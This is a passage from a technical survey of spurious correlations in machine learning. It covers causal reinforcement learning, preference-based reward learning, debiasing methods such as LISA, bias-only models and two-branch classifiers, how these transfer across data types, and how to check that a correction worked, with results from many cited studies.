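One response is to calculate a range instead of a single number. The recordings don't show how shots to the centre would have done in the 70% of situations where the demonstrator aimed elsewhere. Always aiming for the centre could therefore win anywhere from 27% of the time, if all those shots failed, to 97%, if they all succeeded. The range is valid but often too wide to show which action is better. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) builds on this approach for robot control. It uses confounded recordings to learn additional reward signals, which guide an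 agent that can act and explore for itself.

The demonstrator's choices can also inform the learner. If the learner knew that the demonstrator was about to aim for the centre, it could infer that the opponent was in a corner. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises policies that take the intended action into account before choosing the real one. These policies need access to that intention while they are running, which old recordings do not provide.

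Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *BECAUSE*, adapt the causal model behind RSC-SAC to recordings. They distinguish hidden causes that link states to the demonstrator's actions from hidden causes within the environment. Their method has three parts:

1. Learn features of each state and action, and features of the next state. Statistical tests then determine which of the former influence which of the latter, and the model drops all other links.
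2. Reweight the estimated links to compensate for the demonstrator's preferences.
3. Plan with the learned model, but subtract a penalty from the reward of any step unlike those in the recordings.

The method assumes that the links stay the same when the hidden causes change. Across nine tasks that matched the recordings, it succeeded 73.3% of the time, compared with 57.9% when the model kept every link. On nine tasks with a changed environment, the success rates were 43.0% and 33.2%. Removing the penalty in step 3 lowered success on the changed tasks to 32.4%, so penalizing unfamiliar situations helped about as much there as finding the causal links.

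The quality of the recordings mattered even more in a test with camera images, where the agent had to find keys and open doors. After the number of doors changed, the method succeeded 71.6% of the time with recordings of a moderately skilled player and 5.9% with recordings of random actions. A causal model cannot compensate for a lack of data on situations that rarely appear in the recordings.

Causal methods have rarely been used outside simulators so far. In January 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* reported no known real-world deployment in which an agent learning online explicitly used a causal graph to learn faster.

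### Rewards learned from preferences

All the methods so far assume that the recorded or received reward is correct. For many robot tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward, so a person compares pairs of recorded movements and a network learns a reward from the choices, as with reward models for language. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for spurious correlations that the network learns from these choices.

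In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues measured the harm from causal confusion on three simulated robot tasks. They used a known reward to label 52,326 pairs without errors, trained a reward network on the labels, and then trained a policy on the network's reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
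|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked new pairs almost perfectly, but the policies trained on them did badly. On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failed policy 45.0 points and a successful one only 3.4, so poor policy training was not the reason.

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one. Suppose the reward is minus the signed distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, with positive distances in front of the face. A spoon 20 cm in front scores −20 and one at the mouth scores 0, which is the right order. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth scores +10, so the robot learns to move the spoon past the person's head.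 The reaching robot learned to spin because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the data. It spun much faster than anything in the training pairs, so a slight bias toward speed produced a large reward.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. Hiding relevant inputs was worse. When information about the food was hidden from the reward network, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising policies for leaving the range of the training data, which made performance even worse.

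A comparison reveals only which movement someone prefers, so Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add the reason. Their robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, but in training the larger cube always has the same colour in a given task. Each comparison comes with a sentence such as "the cube is larger". The method, ReCouPLe, works as follows:

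1. A fixed language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ, and a trainable network turns each movement into a list φ of the same length.
2. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

   part along the reason = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) × ψ

3. Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the part along the reason to explain the preference by itself.
4. A penalty pushes the remainder to give both movements the same reward, and another stops the part along the reason from taking over the whole reward.

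Hwang and colleagues trained rewards on camera images from two tasks, then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward still favoured the larger cube. In the picking task, ordinary preference learning was right 16.7% of the time, so it mostly followed colour, while ReCouPLe was right 70.7% of the time. With four training tasks, ordinary learning rose to 53.3% and ReCouPLe to 96.0%.

The number of tasks probably matters because a reason given in words does not identify which pixels show size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could associate "larger" with redness and still satisfy all the penalties. In each of these experiments, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, so only size matched the shared reason in every task. The tasks served the same purpose as environments in invariant learning.

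The method does not need a reason for every comparison. In a version of the picking task with positions instead of images, accuracy after the colour swap was 82.0% with all the reasons, 78.3% with a quarter of them and 54.0% for ordinary learning on a single task. Hwang and colleagues generated both the preferences and the reasons automatically in simulation. People's reasons may be vaguer or mistaken, and the method would then train the reward to follow the wrong feature.

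## Moving a method to another kind of data

Researchers developed most of these methods for one kind of data. Someone with another kind, such as a table of patient records, may be able to reuse a method's principle, its algorithm or both. For instance, giving extra weight to examples on which the spurious feature misleads the model makes sense for any input, but an algorithm that pastes birds onto new backgrounds needs photographs. Even an algorithm that runs unchanged on the new data may improve accuracy much less than it did on the original data.

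### What each method assumes

The table shows how well five kinds of data meet the main assumptions. Tabular data have one row per example and one column per property, such as age, blood pressure or hospital.

| Assumption | Images | Text | Graphs | Acting agents | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels (reweighting, Group DRO, last-layer retraining) | If someone annotates the background or attribute | Easy for a known word, hard for style | Easy for size or scaffold, hard for an unknown subgraph | Seldom, though changes of action can serve as a rare group | Easy if the spurious feature has a column |
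| Environment labels (IRM, V-REx) | Hospital or camera, if recorded | Source or writer, if recorded | Assay, if recorded | Different tasks or simulator settings | Hospital, region or year, often a column |
| The model learns the spurious feature first (Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure) | Often, for backgrounds | Sometimes; on MultiNLI most early mistakes had other causes | Mainly when the spurious part predicts the label better | Copying the last action is easy to learn, but recordings rarely expose it | Depends on the columns and the model |
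| Separable parts (masking, recombining, DIR) | Backgrounds yes, texture and compression no | Rarely, except in paired texts such as premise and hypothesis | Sometimes, but the border is often unclear | State variables yes, camera images with difficulty | Columns yes, but one may reveal another |
| Label-preserving edits (counterfactual examples, augmentation) | Usually, for backgrounds and colours | Yes, but someone has to check the edits | Risky, since one atom can change the label | In a simulator | Easy to make, hard to check |
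| Power to intervene (DAgger, domain randomisation) | No | No | Only with new laboratory tests | Yes, unless only recordings exist | Only with a new experiment |

A user can easily sort a table's rows into groups or delete a column, but deleting a column may not remove the information it holds. Suppose the records come from two hospitals and only one of them runs a certain blood test. After the user deletes the hospital column, a model can still infer the hospital from the gaps in the blood-test column. Similarly, in driving data, a model can infer the driver's previous action from the car's speed even when the brake light is covered.

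Edits can also produce impossible records, such as when a patient's age is changed from 30 to 80 but the pregnancy column still reads "yes". Ding and colleagues' method of swapping state variables, which also works on lists of numbers, can create similarly impossible combinations. In supervised learning, the user also has to decide whether the label still applies after the swap.

Whether a model learns the spurious feature first depends on the dataset more than on the data type. Fazla and Hashemi's condition for this involves only the strengths of the two features and the share of examples that follow the correlation. Just Train Twice also needs a way to stop training early. For boosted decision trees, which are common for tabular data, limiting the number of trees could do this, but this is an extrapolation from neural networks.

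Every method needs some assumptions. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that every learning algorithm fails on some family of related data distributions. One fixed predictor is right 90% of the time on every distribution in that family, but the algorithm, given labelled examples from one distribution, does no better than a coin flip on another. As in the impossibility result for graphs, the proof constructs two cases that produce the same training data but need different predictors. This proof, however, does not depend on the type of input.

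### Destroying the core feature on purpose

A user who cannot name the spurious feature may still know something about the core feature. Puli and colleagues turn this knowledge into a bias-only model:

1. Choose a change to the input that destroys the core feature but leaves likely spurious features in place. They call this a semantic corruption.
2. Train a model to predict the label from the corrupted inputs. If it does better than chance, it must be using spurious features.
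3. Use this model as the bias-only model in an existing correction method, such as a product of experts.
4. Apply the corrected model to intact inputs.

For images, the method cuts each one into small squares and shuffles them. The outline of a bird disappears, but the squares still show water or leaves. For sentence pairs, the method shuffles words, or short runs of words, within each sentence. "Jon speaks but Bob does not" may become "Bob speaks but Jon does not", so the model can no longer determine who spoke. Negation words and the word overlap between the two sentences remain.

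A small example with three numbers shows why this works. The label, 1, 2 or 3, determines which number has its sign flipped:

label 1: (−z, z, z)

label 2: (z, −z, z)

label 3: (z, z, −z)

The value z is the spurious feature because its correlation with the label varies in strength between settings. Shuffling the three numbers destroys the position of the minus sign but preserves their sum, z, so a model trained on the shuffled numbers can use only z. Shuffling works in this table-like example because all three columns hold the same kind of quantity. Shuffling a patient's age, weight and blood pressure would also garble the spurious features, so for most tables the equivalent would be to hide the core columns.

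One of the methods that Puli and colleagues combine with these corruptions gives each training example

weight = overall share of its label / probability that the bias-only model gives its label

If the two classes are equally common and the background matches the bird 90% of the time, an accurate bias-only model gives waterbirds a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 on water and 0.5/0.1 = 5 on land. The reweighted data differ from data weighted with the true background labels by at most m × ε, where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the probabilities from the two bias-only models. The factor m is an upper limit on the typical size of 1/p, where p is the new model's probability. Measuring ε requires labels for the spurious feature. Without them, the bound describes what a good corruption has to achieve but can't be used to confirm that a particular one achieves it.

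The table compares the corruptions with the usual version of each method. "Masked" means hiding the centre of the image, or the premise in a sentence pair. The Just Train Twice rows give worst-group accuracy, and the other rows give average accuracy on a test set that breaks the correlation. In the X-ray task, the network has to detect an enlarged heart, and the spurious feature is the hospital.

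| Method and data | Standard training | Usual version | Shuffled | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Waterbirds | 68.0% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Reweighting, chest X-rays | 65.3% | 81.7% (hospital known) | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 72.0% | 86.5% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| Just Train Twice, MultiNLI | 67.9% | 71.3% | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| Product of experts, HANS | 63.6% | 66.3% (clues known) | 66.7% | 64.5% |
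| Weighted loss, HANS | 63.6% | 69.3% (clues known) | 68.4% | 65.2% |

Shuffling worked for both images and text, and in most rows it nearly matched or exceeded the usual version. The gains are much larger on Waterbirds than on HANS, mainly because the underlying corrections added only 3 to 6 points on HANS even with full knowledge of the clues. Masking the premise did worse than shuffling on HANS because it removes word overlap, the clue that HANS tests.

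Arbitrary damage to the input is a less reliable substitute. With Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, random crops gave 75.0% and random noise 71.0%, both well below the usual version. But with reweighting, noise reached 82.0%, perhaps because strong noise hides a bird's outline before it hides the colour of the background.

Shuffling works on the assumption that the core feature spans the whole input and the spurious feature fits into a small piece. If photographs of cows often include a dog, shuffling destroys the dog too, so the bias-only model cannot learn this spurious feature or help the main model avoid it. A small core feature, such as a beak or the word "not", may survive shuffling. The bias-only model then learns it, which reduces the main model's reliance on it.

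Choosing the size of the pieces also requires some knowledge of the spurious feature. For HANS, Puli and colleagues chose the size with 1,000 examples from the HANS training set, and for Just Train Twice they used validation data with group labels. They tested the method only on images and text. A graph version might rewire the edges at random, which would break up a functional group but keep the number and types of atoms.

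### Mixing pairs of examples

LISA, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, needs no bias-only model. It blends two training examples and their labels, using a random number λ between 0 and 1:

mixed input = λ × first input + (1 − λ) × second input

mixed label = λ × first label + (1 − λ) × second label

This blending, known as mixup, is a common way to reduce overfitting. LISA differs in how it chooses the pairs. Some pairs have the same label but different values of the spurious feature, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. If λ averages one half, the mixed images of both waterbirds and landbirds contain equal amounts of water and land on average, so the background no longer predicts the class. Other pairs have the same background but different labels. In these mixed images, the label changes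 with λ while the background stays the same, so the network has to use the birds to predict the label.

Images can be blended pixel by pixel, but words can't be blended directly. Yao and colleagues therefore apply the same principle to text by blending the lists of numbers that BERT produces for whole texts. For CivilComments, which has eight demographic groups instead of two backgrounds, they also blend only pairs with the same label.

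The table gives worst-group accuracies. In the coloured-digit task, the network classifies digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and colour is the spurious feature.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Extra weight for small groups | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 66.3% |
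| V-REx | 70.2% | 73.6% | 86.7% | 64.9% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| Any pairs, with extra weight for small groups | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

LISA performed best on three datasets and came second to Group DRO on Waterbirds. But a simpler method, giving small groups extra weight, achieves most of the same gain over standard training. LISA beats it by 1.2 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CivilComments and 6.0 on CelebA.

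Yao and colleagues also tested the methods on five datasets whose test data come from new sources, such as another hospital. LISA scored higher than standard training on all five, with gains ranging from 0.9 points on product reviews to 6.8 points on tissue images from a new hospital. The 6.8-point gain is uncertain because scores on that dataset varied by more than 6 points between runs. On three of the five datasets, the source was only weakly associated with the label, and ignoring the source when choosing pairs worked best. The gains on those three are therefore weak evidence that LISA corrects spurious correlations.

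Although IRM's penalty can be computed for any input and any set of environments, IRM scored below standard training on all five. The worst case was RxRx1, a collection of cell images from 51 batches of experiments, where IRM reached 8.2% and standard training reached 29.9%.

LISA needs several examples with the same label, so Yao and colleagues consider it hard to apply to object detection or to models that generate text or images. Tables can contain categories such as blood type, which can't be averaged the way ages can, so a network for tables would probably have to blend examples in a hidden layer rather than at the input.

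### A correction inside the classifier

Qu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Modality-Agnostic Debiasing for Single Domain Generalization*, set out to build a method that does not depend on the data type. They train on data from one source and test on others, with no group or environment labels. Their method leaves the input alone and changes only the classifier at the end of the network, which gets two branches:

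1. For each class, the biased branch has several sets of weights, called heads. Only one head has to recognise an example, so one can respond to grass and another to the texture of an animal's skin.
2. For the first few passes through the data, only the biased branch learns to predict labels. Qu and colleagues expect simplicity bias to make it pick up the spurious features.
3. A penalty pushes the general branch's weights to be at right angles to those of the biased branch. For each class, it adds up (biased weights · general weights)² over the heads, after scaling all weights to length 1.
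4. The general branch then learns to predict labels too, while the biased branch and the penalty stay in place.
5. At test time, the general branch works alone.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on pictures in different styles (PACS), photographs from different collections (VLCS), 3D point clouds and Amazon reviews of different kinds of products. A point cloud describes an object by the coordinates of points on its surface. The table compares the method with Mixstyle and DSU, two augmentation methods for images. Mixstyle blends the style statistics of two pictures inside the network, and DSU varies those statistics at random.

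| Method | Picture styles | Photo collections | Point clouds | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.3% | 59.6% | 34.6% | 73.2% |
| Mixstyle | 52.5% | 59.6% | 33.8% | 73.7% |
| DSU | 59.0% | 62.8% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| Two branches | 50.8% | 63.0% | 37.9% | 74.6% |
| DSU and two branches | 60.2% | 63.7% | 36.5% | 75.6% |

DSU gained almost 10 points when the training and test data differed in style. On point clouds, which have no colour or texture, both augmentation methods did slightly worse than standard training. The two-branch classifier improved accuracy on all four tasks, but only by 1.4 to 3.4 points. A specialised method therefore helps much more when its assumption fits the data, and combining it with a more general method can help.

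Of these experiments, the one on reviews is the closest to a test on tabular data. Qu and colleagues represented each review by 5,000 features for single words and two-word phrases, ignoring their order, and used an ordinary fully connected network. The gain averaged 1.5 points across the four product types used for training, with a small loss for kitchen appliances. But thousands of similar word columns are quite unlike a medical table with 20 columns that all mean different things.

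The general branch may not avoid spurious features, because two branches with weights at right angles can still behave the same way. For example, if two of the network's internal features always have the same value, a branch with weights (1, 0) and a branch with weights (0, 1) give identical answers. Also, if the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, the biased branch will learn the core feature and the penalty will push the general branch away from it.

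Qu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that this did not happen. On photographs reduced to their coarse patterns, which tend to generalise better than fine ones, their method was nearly 10 points more accurate than standard training. Starting both branches at the same time cut the gain on the photo collections from 3.4 to 0.9 points, so the order of training matters.

### Images and sentences as graphs

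The GOOD benchmark contains handwritten digits and sentences converted into graphs, which makes it possible to change the format while keeping much of the content. In GOOD-CMNIST, each node is a patch of neighbouring pixels from a coloured digit. Two studies from 2025 report these accuracies:

| Method | Shen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.6% | 27.8% |
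| IRM | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| DIR | 22.5% | 26.2% |
| IGM | 34.0% | – |
| GALA | 40.6% | – |
| EQuAD | 40.3% | 49.0% |
| The study's own method | 41.3% | 55.3% |

IGM, which simulates new environments by altering the training graphs, and EQuAD are both designed for graphs. IRM gained 1 to 3 points here, but on Yao and colleagues' coloured digits in image form, it raised average accuracy from 27.8% to 72.1%. The change of format is only one possible reason for this difference, since the image task has two classes and the graph task has ten. GOOD also offers both covariate and concept shifts, and if the graph scores come from a covariate shift, they partly measure how accurately a network classifies digits in unfamiliar colours.

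DIR did worse than standard training in both studies. It looks for the part of the graph that determines the label, but the colour is on the digit itself, so no choice of nodes or edges can separate colour from shape. Decompose-and-Compose had the same trouble with hair colour and hair volume in CelebA. This overlap probably doesn't fully explain DIR's results, because GALA and the method of Qiu and colleagues also select parts of the graph, and both did much better than standard training.

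The newer scores also depend on more than how well a method corrects for spurious features. When Shen and colleagues represented each digit by one typical point instead of several, their method's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 20.6%, below that of standard training. In Qiu and colleagues' method, a reward for large internal values is meant to identify the core subgraph, but the method still scored 49.6% without it. EQuAD's scores differ by almost 9 points between the studies, so small differences between methods mean little.

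For text, GOOD turns each sentence into a graph of words joined by grammatical relations, and the test sentences differ in length from the training sentences. On sentences from film reviews (SST2), Qiu and colleagues report 80.5% for standard training, 80.8% for IRM, 81.6% for DIR and 83.7% for their own method. On Twitter posts, they report 57.0%, 57.7%, 56.8% and 59.8% for the same methods in the same order.

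Qiu and colleagues' method gained about 3 points on sentence graphs and 27.5 on digit graphs. The format and the algorithm were the same, so the gain must depend largely on the content and on what changes between training and test. The Twitter results show that a correction may not help much even when accuracy under standard training is low. Short posts may simply be hard to classify.

### Reward models that ignore the image

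Researchers have also applied the idea of a bias-only model to models that take both images and text. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that take an image, a question and two answers, and should score the better answer higher. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of three preference datasets and tested each resulting model on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the training dataset, but 68.1% across the six combinations where the training and test datasets differed.

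To find out why, they trained the same models without the images. Accuracy on pairs from the same dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average, so the models could predict the preferred answer almost as well from the text alone. On one dataset, POVID, the text-only model was right 99.5% of the time. Its creators had produced the worse answers by adding invented details to correct ones, and a model can learn to spot such additions without checking them against the image.

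Answer length was another clue. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in one dataset, but in only 31.5% in another. The text-only models remained accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths, so other clues must have been present too.

The models that saw the images had learned the same clues. On test pairs from other datasets, they were 39.5 points less accurate on pairs the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Part of this gap may come from pairs that are hard for any model.

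The correction trains a text-only model alongside a full model. It weights each image-text pair with the formula from Learning from Failure, using the text-only model as the bias-only model, so the full model learns mostly from pairs whose text is misleading or insufficient. Removing the image is enough to build the bias-only model, so the method doesn't require knowing the particular clues in the text.

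Average accuracy on the six shifted tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on pairs from the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the shifted tests. Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to questions about images. The corrected models chose better answers on average in all nine comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. On one test, choosing answers with an uncorrected model lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while using the corrected version raised it to 44.5.

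The method assumes that a good judgement requires the image. If an answer is worse because it contradicts itself, the text-only model will correctly rank it lower, and the pair will get a low weight even though it is useful for training. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the text-only model with an image-only or background-only one to correct for other spurious features, but they have not tested this.

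### What carries over to general supervised learning

Methods that use group labels are the easiest to move to another kind of data. Reweighting, subsampling and Group DRO need only a label and a group for each example, so they can work with images, text, graphs or tables. Their gains vary with the strength of the correlation, as results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI showed. They are a natural choice for a table with a column suspected of a spurious correlation with the label, because that column can be used to form the groups without extra annotation.

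Last-layer retraining is less general. It requires a network with usable features in its last hidden layer, so it cannot be applied to boosted trees. In 2026 results, its gains also varied across text tasks in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments and across datasets for CHORD.

IRM and V-REx rest on the most general principle, since any kind of data may come from several environments, and their penalties apply to almost any network. But their gains are the least dependable. IRM helped on coloured digits but did worse than standard training on all five datasets where Yao and colleagues tested it on data from new sources.

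Bias-only models have worked in the most settings, including photographs, sentence pairs, graphs and reward models. The weighting formulas carry over almost unchanged, but the bias-only model has to be redesigned for each setting, by shuffling patches, hiding a premise or removing an image. The gain depends on how well the model isolates the spurious feature. For a table, the user could train it on only the columns suspected of being spurious.

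When a method cuts, masks or edits the input, usually only its principle transfers to another kind of data. A procedure for swapping image backgrounds can't be applied to molecules, and its results on photographs are weak evidence of how well an equivalent for molecules would work. The same is true of image augmentation, as the point cloud example showed.

Moving a method to tabular data calls for particular caution because there is little direct evidence that it will work. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that just removing columns that look non-causal will not improve accuracy.

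Methods that rely on intervention do not work on a fixed dataset, but people can apply the same principle when they collect new data. For example, a hospital could assign patients to scanners at random so that the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis.

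## Checking that the correction worked

A correction can improve the score its user tracks without making the model more reliable. The user may have tuned the correction with labels that won't be available in practice. The model may have switched to a different cue, or stopped responding to a relevant feature.

### Tuning without group labels

Every correction has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and users choose them by comparing scores on validation data. If the score is worst-group accuracy, choosing the settings requires group labels even when training doesn't. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods, including some designed to work without group labels, and selects the best version of each by worst-group accuracy. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how well they would work for a user without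 group labels.

Removing the labels from the validation set can eliminate the gain. On CelebA, Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with the labels and 40.6% without them.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a method that needs no group labels at any stage. The method trains a network until it fits the training data, applies a fixed perturbation to every training input and records which predictions flip. The network classifies examples that follow the spurious correlation by one shared rule, so their predictions are stable. It fits the exceptions one by one, and their predictions flip much more often. Rebalancing the data with the examples detected this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using true group labels gave 85.8%, 5 points higher.

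Standard training also performs worse when no group labels are available for tuning. It did well in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, but LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that this comparison involved extensive tuning with group labels. A fair test therefore withholds group labels from the baseline as well as the correction.

One substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, which requires only class labels. LaBonte and colleagues used it to choose between several ways of balancing the classes, and on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments it led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy. Another score that needs no group labels led to a different choice only on Waterbirds, where the result was 1.2 points worse. This is encouraging, but they compared only a few options. Blond men make up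 only about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so accuracy on the blond class is a rough guide to accuracy on blond men.

Average validation accuracy can also work if the validation data resemble the deployment data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports strong worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with this approach. A validation set with the same bias as the training data would favour models that rely on the shortcut.

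Group labels don't help much if the rare groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections on image collections with 800 training and 200 validation images. In their symmetric version, 98% of each class followed the correlation, which left two validation images in each rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one model is right on 80% of images from a rare group, another is right on 60%, and their errors are independent, the better model scores higher on two images only 46% of the time. Delzer and Bender conclude that tuning is unreliable under these conditions.

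Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistent method in their study, comes with a score called feedback accuracy that needs no group labels. The method changes each image just enough to flip the model's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits that changed the correct label, according to the teacher. If brightening the background is enough to flip the answer, the teacher will judge that the label hasn't changed, and the score will be low. The teacher has to be an expert, although an unbiased model can take the expert's place in experiments.

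### When longer training undoes the correction

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks without early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual. They balanced the classes rather than the groups, by subsampling, drawing from both classes equally often (upsampling), or giving the smaller class more weight in the loss (upweighting).

The larger class is 5.7 times the size of the smaller one in CelebA and 7.9 times in CivilComments. On both datasets, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with upsampling and upweighting, to a level no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because they saw each of its examples so often. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that balancing the groups by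 upsampling or upweighting can cause a similar collapse, as upweighting did on MultiNLI.

Subsampling avoided the collapse but did harm on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 keeps only about 56 of the 184 pictured on water. Landbirds then make up 5% of the images with water, down from 15%, so water becomes a stronger sign of a waterbird. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them.

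A compromise is to discard part of the larger class and then draw equally from both classes. This did best on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with 81.1% and 77.6% worst-group accuracy, while subsampling did best on CelebA, with 74.1%.

Users should measure accuracy on the rare groups after every pass through the data, and again if they change the size of the model. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. With unsuitable balancing or none, larger networks did no better or did worse.

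### Testing for other cues

Real photographs have many spurious cues, not just one like the cue planted in Waterbirds. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens to a second cue when a method corrects for the first. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually appear with forest roads and animals.

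The background and the object are independent within each class, so both match the car in 90.25% of the images and neither does in 0.25%. The supplement to the conference version of *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 4,000 training images per class, so about 10 images in each class have both an unusual background and an unusual object.

Li and colleagues measure reliance on the background by

background gap = average accuracy − accuracy with an unusual background and a usual object

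and reliance on the object in the same way. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. With background labels alone, Group DRO reduced the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points but widened the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9. With object labels alone, it nearly eliminated the object gap but doubled the background gap. The table converts these gaps into accuracies.

| Method | Labels used | Average | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
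|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Both, for tuning only | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | Both, for tuning only | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

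With background labels, Group DRO raised accuracy on the hardest images, where both cues mislead, from about 28% to 39.5%, but accuracy fell by 17 points on images where only the object was unusual. Worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown that drop.

Methods that guess which examples are exceptions have the same difficulty, because a network learns the cues at different times. After one pass through the data, the answers of a network with standard training matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were just over 70%. When Just Train Twice collected its mistakes after one pass, the background gap was 8.1 points and the object gap was 13.3. When it collected them after two passes, the gaps were 23.3 and 5.3, so one extra pass changed which cue the method corrected.

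Li and colleagues also found an unexpected cue in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a similar watermark to test images lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Corrections for texture or background increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. But the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so this increase corresponds to three images and is much weaker evidence than the results from UrbanCars.

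Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each cue on images with that cue altered. Another classifier sets each layer's weight for a given image. The method had the highest accuracy in the table on images with both cues unusual, but it requires a list of the cues to alter. Nobody can test for every possible cue, and Jiang and colleagues note that most benchmarks cover only a few predefined ones. A practical minimum is to list every cue one can label or edit, then measure the effect of each, separately and in combination, before and after the correction.

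### Edits that should change the answer

A model can become insensitive to a cue by ignoring too much. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, studied this with a task whose correct answers they can compute exactly. A network receives a graph whose edges have weights and has to identify the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes. The tree omits an edge exactly when that edge is the heaviest on some cycle. They used three edits:

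- A bridge graft attaches a new subgraph by a single edge. No cycle can pass through that edge, so every original edge keeps its label.
- A two-edge attachment connects a new subgraph at two points, which creates a cycle through old and new edges. If the heaviest edge on the cycle is an original one with weight 9, it drops out of the tree. Dong and Qin kept only cases where an original label changed.
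- A weight edit attaches nothing. It lowers the weight of an unused edge until that edge replaces another in the tree.

Invariance training used bridge grafts to train the network to ignore attached material. The table shows results for a graph transformer on 16-node graphs with 16-node attachments. A violation is a changed prediction on any original edge after a bridge graft, so fewer violations are better. A response is a changed prediction on an edge whose correct label has changed.

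| Training | Violations | Responses to two-edge attachments | Responses to weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Grafted graphs added, no penalty | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Grafted graphs and a strong penalty on changed predictions | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty alone | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Weak penalty on the internal representation | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |

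Accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed. A developer who tested only accuracy, violations and weight edits would have concluded that invariance training had no downside. Only the tests with two-edge attachments showed that the network had become less responsive to attachments that change the answer. Its training had never included such attachments, so the network could reduce its loss by responding less to all attachments.

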